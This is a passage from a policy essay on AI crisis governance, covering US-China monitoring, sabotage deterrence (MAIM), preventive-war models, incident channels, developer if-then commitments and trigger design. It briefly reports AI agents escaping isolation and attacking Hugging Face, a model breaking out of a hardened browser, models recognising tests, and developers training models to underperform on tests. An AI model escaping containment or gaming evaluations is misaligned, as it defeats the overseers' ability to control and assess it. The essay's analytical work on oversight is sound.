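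Inspectors would also find it hard to separate military from civilian AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two are often functionally identical. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn the other state's military and commercial secrets.

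In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that counting a rival's chips can reveal little about its AI capability. DeepSeek's R1 model needed much less money and equipment than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. But DeepSeek had published papers on its methods during 2024, so inattention may explain their surprise just as well as secrecy does.

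Records of chip sales are also becoming less informative about China. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States had just tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Export controls may slow a rival, but if it switches to domestic chips, American officials can no longer use sales records to track its chip supply.

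Espionage could fill many of these gaps, and Arnold thinks China has the easier task. Security at American developers is lax, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. One advantage for American analysts is that leading Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to examine.

### Sabotage as a question of timing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would allow a rival to become the only state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that controlled such an AI might develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of the AI, every other state would be in danger too. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured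 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe measures a state could take against a rival's AI programme. The state would begin by spying, which at most companies would require only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then fire missiles at them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

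"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals will act before a project "nears completion". So there has to be a visible point at which the project is dangerous enough to justify sabotage but can still be stopped. The paper proposes that this point be the start of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year. A rival that needed six months to notice would have missed the equivalent of five years of research.

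Suppose a rival needs five months to detect a recursion and three more to decide on sabotage and carry it out. If the recursion takes 12 months to produce superintelligence, the rival has four months to spare. If it takes six, the rival is two months late. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put it at months to years. Both figures are forecasts, since nobody has observed a recursion. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to act on some earlier sign, with much weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

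### Whether a rival would notice and understand

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, taking China as the state that fears falling behind.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
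| If so, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would hold back American AI. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 39% if each were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

His doubts about the first claim are mostly about whether a rival would understand what it observes. Chinese spies may follow American developers closely, but many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence, so they could see every step and still not be alarmed. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than finding out how far a company has got with it.

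Even a well-informed Chinese government might not know when to act. Delaney points out that automated research can increase gradually, and that the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Wohlstetter's "slow Pearl Harbors" posed the same difficulty, but here a mistaken response could start a war between nuclear powers.

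Arnold adds that a government would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, and that spying is itself provocative because stolen files could also help the spying government catch up. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. The threat of sabotage would also give a leading developer a reason to claim that it was behind, so such a claim would be very weak evidence.

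Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want states to agree on the steps of escalation, discuss what would provoke them, and allow inspections. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, though nobody has tested that threshold.

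The reply is right about the race, but it does not remove the objection. A state that has prepared to sabotage its rivals can act on poor evidence more easily, and may therefore do it more often. The comparison with cyberattacks is also imperfect, because both sides would recognise a national blackout, whereas American and Chinese officials might disagree for months about whether a recursion had begun. Delaney offers a better comparison. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot one down, but the uncertainty probably makes its pilots more careful.

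Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that there is no obvious threshold for attack and that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. The second objection applies much more to missile strikes than to covert sabotage. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse, hide and harden its data centres so that an attack would not be worth attempting.

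Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, write that a state that hardens its data centres despite repeated warnings would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state that only feared sabotage would have just as good a reason to harden them, so the step is weak evidence of aggression. An underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so rivals would probably see the work and could argue about its purpose for years.

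### When fighting looks better than waiting

Political scientists have studied why a state would start an avoidable war merely because its rival is growing stronger. Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100 units. One has an AI project that may give it overwhelming power, which would let it cut its rival's share from 50 units to 5. The rival could end the project by going to war now, but it would lose 20 units. By the action rule, it should fight if it thinks the probability of otherwise losing 45 units is above 20/45, or about 44%.

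The leading state would rather promise its rival 35 units than be attacked, and the rival would prefer that to a war, which would leave it with 30. But once the leader has overwhelming power, it has no reason to keep the promise. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that such a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

If the project would leave the weaker state with 35 units, that state should not fight even if the project is certain to succeed, because the state would lose 15 units by waiting and 20 by fighting. If the shift is large but the state would lose 40 units by fighting, the threshold for fighting rises to 89%. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even very capable AI would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Leaders who agree with him should expect a smaller shift. In the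 same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether those beliefs are correct.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add that the rising state chooses whether to seek more power. If its rival would clearly see the attempt and attack in response, the rising state does better not to try, and there is no war. If the rising state can hide the attempt, it may try in the hope of going unnoticed, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why the United States fought Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have.

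Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), model a nuclear weapons programme that advances over time while a rival state receives imperfect reports of its progress. The rival can wait while success seems distant, but has more reason to attack as it comes to believe that success is near. A state watching a rival's AI programme might never receive a report clear enough to convince it that success is near.

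All three models concern war, but a state usually loses less by sabotaging a project than by going to war, so sabotage needs less evidence. Suppose the weaker state loses 2 units by attempting sabotage and has a 50% chance of stopping the project. If the danger is real, sabotage prevents 22.5 units of loss on average, so the threshold is only about 9%. At that threshold, about ten out of eleven sabotaged projects would have been harmless. If sabotage also had a one in five chance of starting a war in which the state lost another 20 units, its average loss from sabotage would be 6 units and the threshold would rise to 27%. A government that regards cyber sabotage as a safe alternative to war may attack on much too little evidence.

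### Slow and sudden progress

Under these models, slow progress should make war less likely. If the leader gains a little each year, it still needs peace with its rival the year after and can offer concessions that it has reason to honour. Mazarr expects this kind of progress, with superintelligence arriving in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not yet foresee a moment of profound disadvantage. But slow change also makes it easy for the weaker state to put off responses it ought to make, such as protecting its own networks.

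A jump that nobody expects would probably not cause a preventive war either, since the jump would be over before anyone could respond. War is more likely when both sides expect a jump but cannot tell when it will come. Each may then fear that the other is about to attack, and may want to attack first.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the ambiguous one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development would be safer if rivals could observe it.

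The length of the ambiguous period does affect the risk. If the chance of an attack on a false alarm is 2% a year, it adds up to about 33% over twenty years but only 10% over five. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which makes the benefit of speed look large. But she also assumed that governments could observe test results and the scale of training. Faster development in secret would shorten the ambiguous period but also leave less time to detect anything. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the race is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and that faster progress will make the consequences worse. If going four times as fast made an attack or a serious accident four times as likely each year, the total risk would stay about the same.

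### Restraint that a rival could believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use overwhelming power to destroy a rival. Some costly signals would not help much, because an aggressive government would gladly send them too while waiting for the power to dominate everyone.

They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make such an attack very difficult or impossible. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This has some value as a signal, but it is far from a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A harmless model could also help invent an ordinary weapon or build a successor without the same limits.

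Reassurance need not be perfect, however, if the rival already doubts that overwhelming power is possible or that the other state will get it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that such power is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it if so, and an 80% chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplying these, they should put the danger at about 51%, which is above the 44% threshold for war in the example. If American restraint persuaded them to lower the last estimate to 65%, the danger would fall to about 42%, below the threshold, even though they would still think the United States would probably use such power against China if it had it.

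Such reassurance would have to cover companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A promise from the US government would mean little to them if they thought an American company could break it.

Verification would have to establish that the AI systems a rival knows about are within agreed limits and that there are no others. Inspectors could check the known systems by examining training runs at declared data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether it complied, which would protect trade secrets, though they call the idea speculative. Ruling out other systems requires tracking large numbers of chips, so that nobody can equip a secret site.

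Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is conducting a forbidden training run. Inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs at declared sites, but half of all forbidden runs would be at secret sites. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls only to 35%, which is still above the 27% threshold for sabotage. If chip tracking reduced the share of forbidden runs at secret sites to one in ten, finding nothing would lower the probability to 16%. Neither inspections nor chip tracking would reveal how a company used a model after training it, so inspectors would also need records of what the chips were doing from day to day.

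Better verification would be useful whether Hendrycks or Mazarr is right. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. That is possible, but a state that expected sabotage might also worry that inspectors were choosing targets for it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026",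 according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. A few days before these announcements, Bessent said the two sides wanted a common understanding of major risks, including agents that escape control (星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)).

The channel could prevent Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack by the US government, for example if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry. Beijing would have almost no reason to believe a denial made after the ministry discovered the break-in. Notice beforehand would be good evidence of an accident, since an attacker would rarely reveal an intrusion that its victim had not noticed. But Washington can give notice only if it knows about the break-in. OpenAI waited 29 days before telling Australia about the Medicare break-in, and no US federal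 law would have required it to tell the American government sooner.

A channel for incidents would also not show either side how close the other was to a dangerous capability. The dialogue might help a little. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both used similar tests, each could interpret the other's published results more easily, though neither would have to publish worrying ones.

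Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. An outside observer would find it very hard to check whether a person had approved an operation or had only been present. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The same day, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

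Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. The leaders' meeting was separate from the promised round of the dialogue. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says the two governments had confirmed that round for 27 November. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day.

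## Tying warnings to action in advance

The American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents before settling its details. If an incident happens before those details are settled, officials on both sides will have to decide under pressure what to report and how to respond to a report. They could decide this in advance by agreeing on triggers, which are observable conditions that set off a stated response.

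### The parts of a trigger

Suppose Britain adopted the following rule. If a model breaks into at least three of ten test networks without human help, UK AISI must certify the result within seven days. The developer cannot then give access to any new users or employees until the model passes a security inspection. The technology secretary can lift this restriction for 30 days at a time, but only by publishing the reasons.

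| Part | In the example | Cause of delay it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Break-ins to test networks | Officials argue afresh about what each new result means |
| Level | Three out of ten | People compare a model with the last one and see little change |
| Certifier | UK AISI, within seven days | Whoever interprets the evidence has a stake in the answer |
| Response | No new users until an inspection | Nobody has a plan or the power to carry it out |
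| Override | The minister, for 30 days, with published reasons | Waiting costs officials nothing |

The warning level should mark the point where the response has to begin, well before the danger itself. Officials will find it easier to agree on the level before they know whose model will reach it first.

Who certifies the facts can determine whether a trigger takes effect. Under the Pressler Amendment, aid to Pakistan depended on the president certifying that Pakistan had no bomb, and the president wanted the aid to continue. As a certifier for frontier AI, UK AISI would have the advantage of having no products to sell, but it would need a legal right to test models. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the trigger by refusing access.

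Some official needs the power to override a trigger, because tests can be wrong. If using that power has no consequences for officials, they will use it whenever they want to delay. But a minister whose career would end over an override may go ahead with a response that everyone can see is a mistake. A moderate deterrent is to require officials to publish their reasons and to have each override expire on a set date.

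People who work to prevent wars have the same problem. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues list unclear triggers and ambiguous mandates among the reasons conflict warnings seldom lead to timely action. They call for clear thresholds and a response that agencies have agreed on, but they do not measure how much these would help.

### If-then commitments

Most triggers for frontier AI are in policies that developers wrote for themselves. These policies contain if-then commitments, which have the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that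 twelve companies had one by December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies had promised to publish one, and eight of them had not yet done so.

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy led the company to act on ambiguous evidence. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a dangerous level of capability, so it switched on stricter protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

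Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from the next major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, turned some of the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

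The argument is serious, because each laboratory in the earlier example needed much stronger evidence to act alone than to act together. But a pause that depends on competitors is harder for outsiders to predict or check. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures, and there are currently few ways to verify them. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" if risk could rise gradually without crossing a fixed line.

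The person who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year and thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the same person, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The old pledge was therefore also reassuring, and it may have made laws seem less urgent, though nobody has shown that it did.

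Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role in checking its claims. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A reviewer can say publicly that a report is wrong, but cannot restore the pledge to pause.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a more drastic commitment to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical cyber level, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept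 or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
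| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began a restricted release |

The commitment had some effect. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its first conclusion the night before publishing it, so outsiders learned of the danger while the evidence was still incomplete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to research. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the two-week pause, so the Critical threshold does not account for all of the response.

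But OpenAI did not halt Astra's development. Some training and evaluation continued because that work already met the new security rules. OpenAI can reasonably argue that its framework allowed this, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it had stronger safeguards in place by the time it confirmed that level. However, the company had left the Critical standard unwritten in April 2025, and its announcements in August and September 2026 describe new controls without giving a general standard that outsiders could compare them with.

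There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the model could do such work across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

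The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for the previous model. If attempts were independent, which they are not, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also has other protections, such as screening conversations with software and limiting who can use the most advanced cyber functions. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also set the level, ran most of the tests, designed the response and judged whether it was enough.

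Both companies strengthened their safeguards when their policies called for it, but neither carried out an open-ended halt. Two companies are a small sample, but the result is consistent with competitive pressure. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. Each company writes its own framework, so the law also gives it a reason to promise less.

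### A proposal modelled on bank regulation

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators agreed on Basel III, a set of rules that requires banks to hold more capital if they take more risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for models that developers use internally. Riskier models would automatically need larger "buffers", meaning more testing, tighter isolation and slower expansion. A government office would also look for dangers building up at several companies at once, such as one way to bypass safeguards that works on all their models.

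Three numbers would determine the size of the buffer. Effective compute at risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved. Cumulative red-team hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model fail, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

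The first number is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R are each on a scale from 0 to 1. In Mehta's example, a hypothetical Model X works as a research agent for about 400 employees and can change software that other systems use.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, C | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
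| Autonomy, A | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach, R | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Effective compute at risk | 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Regulators would use the cautious estimate, which puts Model X in that tier. The range for autonomy was wide because the developer had disclosed only part of what the agent could do. A company that discloses less would therefore face stricter rules, which is a good way to respond to vague reassurance.

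Model X also falls short on testing. Experts spent 1,680 hours testing it, but these count as only 588 of the 1,000 the tier requires, mainly because the company's own team did most of the work. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the model further, stop it from changing other software, add no users or tools, and let in independent evaluators. The tier boundary, both minimums and the weights for access are placeholders that a pilot scheme would have to replace with tested values.

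Buffers would normally follow measurements averaged over weeks to a few quarters. Because they would tighten gradually, a developer would have less reason to stop just short of a threshold or rush to cross it. Controls would also tighten at once if a model crossed a declared level on a test of dangerous capability. The office would publish an index of how fast the whole industry was advancing, and would have to explain its decisions publicly when the index rose. Requirements could relax when progress slowed, which might help the scheme survive a change of government.

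The formula is weak at tracking gradual change because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score would halve, though it would be as dangerous as before. A fixed scale would avoid this.

Models in closed test environments would also score too low. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so an assessor would probably have given them a reach close to zero. Mehta adds a small minimum for reach to deal with such cases. But even with the cautious figure for autonomy, Model X would need a reach of about 0.2 to enter the strictest tier, which is more than a small minimum would provide.

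Mehta concedes that the scheme could give false assurance, because the numbers are estimates built on other estimates. Banks learned to choose assumptions that made their risks look smaller, and regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own model could reduce its capital requirement. The equivalent for AI would be standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and auditors who could check the scores. A central bank can lend to failing banks, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a dangerous model has spread.

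### Money released on a flood forecast

Some of the clearest evidence for agreed triggers comes from disaster relief. Before the 2020 monsoon, United Nations agencies and their partners in Bangladesh agreed which flood forecasts for the Jamuna river would release money from the UN's emergency fund. The forecasts reached the first agreed level in early July and the second about a week later. The fund provided about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households before the flood peaked. The trigger removed the slow step of appealing for money, which relief agencies usually have to do after a disaster.

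*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Ashley Pople and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. Three months later, recipients were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions. Because the other households received no money at all, the comparison mainly shows the effect of the cash rather than its early timing. The study also found signs that getting the money even one day earlier helped.

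A river is much easier to measure than an AI model. Its height is a single number that anyone can check, records cover many past floods, and measuring the river doesn't change how it behaves. AI tests become too easy within months, models can recognise some of them, and good results in one field are weak evidence about another. There are also no records of past AI catastrophes to show which test scores came before them. In Bangladesh, a wrong forecast would also have done little harm, because poor households would have received $53 without a flood.

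Some events in AI, such as an agent reaching the open internet without permission, are easier to count than capabilities. A developer could agree in advance to stop that kind of run whenever this happened. OpenAI staff noticed such behaviour in late May 2026, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The commitment would fail if the developer missed the incident or didn't report it, so it would need outside inspectors.

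### Rules for reassuring statements

A government can decide in advance how much weight to give reassuring statements. The simplest rule is to give them none until somebody can check the evidence behind them. In the earlier example of a rival that denied having a programme, this rule would have prevented the four-month delay while losing almost no information. An honest developer or state can still change the government's mind by admitting inspectors.

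A stronger rule requires the developer to show that a model is safe before continuing. Developers usually do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that airlines and nuclear operators already prepare. If the evidence is unclear, the developer then waits by default, rather than continuing as it would now.

Requiring developers to demonstrate safety would also hold up harmless models. Suppose 5 of every 100 models at a given level are dangerous, and developers can demonstrate safety for 80% of the harmless ones. Regulators would hold back 19 harmless models along with the 5 dangerous ones. This may be acceptable for a few of the most capable models, but not for every new product. And if only the developer can check a safety case, regulators still have to take the developer's word that the model is safe.

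Publishing all the evidence together on fixed dates would make gradual change easier to see. Five weak reports that arrive over ten months may never reach the same briefing, but a quarterly report would list them together. Analysts could add them up by a method chosen beforehand, such as CUSUM (cumulative sum). Fixed dates would prevent officials from waiting for a convenient moment to publish. A secret annex could hold details useful to attackers. Yearly reports would be too slow for a capability that doubles every five months.

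Someone must then be able to make ministers respond. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the American cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes that a council of officials and developers meet weekly to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signals is, and what to do if it is true. Its assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency meeting or alert the president. She thinks this would need no new law or agency.

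An official inside the White House can still bury a warning that the president dislikes. An independent office with a legal right to a reply within 30 days would be harder to ignore, even if it could not choose the response. In February 2026, UK AISI measured faster growth in AI models' cyber skills. With a legal right to a reply, it could have required ministers to reply that spring, instead of writing to the prime minister in late November.

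Ministers who decide to wait should put that decision in writing, with their reasons, the evidence that would change their minds and a date for reviewing it. If they turn out to be right, the record will protect them from unfair criticism. Under such a rule, nervous officials might act just to avoid blame, so they should have to justify expensive action in the same way.

### The case against automatic responses

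In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn against triggers that commit a government to a particular response. Dangerous levels of capability are hard to define in advance, experts disagree about what it means when a model reaches one, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change much after any single one of them.

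The lack of response to past milestones is weak evidence against triggers, because hardly anyone had agreed to do anything when models reached those milestones. The other objections are stronger. For example, a government that had based a trigger on the size of training runs in 2023 would have missed much of the progress that came from letting trained models work longer on a problem.

Sarma and colleagues object to fixing the response in advance, but the same study recommends triggers for reassessment. It suggests that officials revisit their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

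Developers can also game a trigger. They might train a model to do badly on a particular test, split a large model into smaller ones, or stop just below the threshold. Keeping the tests secret and changing them would make this harder, but developers would then be unable to check whether the results are fair.

False alarms limit what an automatic response should do. Suppose a government tests 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will produce about 3.4 alarms a year, of which 27% will be real. By the action rule, an alarm then justifies a response that costs less than 27% of the loss it would avert if the alarm is real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to 87%.

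Automatic responses should probably be limited to steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as a second test and a short delay before more people get access. A person should decide on any more serious response by a set deadline. Automatic triggers would be most dangerous between rival states, where a false alarm that led to sabotage could start a war.

### Preparing the response

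A government can also prepare without predicting which danger will come. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain as a cautionary example. An influenza pandemic topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they could with Covid-19. The paper suggests asking instead what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

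The method starts with 28 invented scenarios, made as different from one another as possible, in which people lose control of AI, somebody uses it to seize power, or it helps with biological or cyber attacks. Raters then judge whether each of 65 government capacities, such as cutting off computing power, would be useful in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it, and whether anything could replace it.

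The team did the ratings itself and has so far covered only 13 capacities, each rated at most twice. It judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 beforehand. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under almost every goal a government might choose. The ranking changed when raters counted only measures that could decisively stop a crisis, which restricting a model's deployment could do in 32% of scenarios and mobilising institutions in only 4%. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capacities at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. These results are tentative, but they support inexpensive steps such as naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis.

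*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), published by CNAS, a Washington research group that opposes heavy regulation, recommends much the same for the United States. It calls for better information about frontier AI, contingency plans that would let officials change policy quickly, regular reports to Congress, and exercises with AI companies. It also recommends a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Such a plan would still need a trigger, such as a developer refusing two requests for access in a year.

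China is extending its general emergency system to AI. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that official guidelines now define four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI adds "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release.

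The paper recommends requiring Chinese developers to adopt if-then commitments as part of the first two phases. An existing chain of command should help China respond quickly once officials recognise an emergency. But China's rules have dealt mainly with content and ordinary security, not catastrophe. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety policy they promised. A government that tightly controls information could also use emergency powers over AI to suppress speech.

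Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method does not determine when to act, so preparation cannot replace triggers. But preparation can make triggers more accurate. A prepared government can respond faster, so it can place its triggers closer to the dangerous level of capability, where the evidence should be better and fewer harmless models will set them off.
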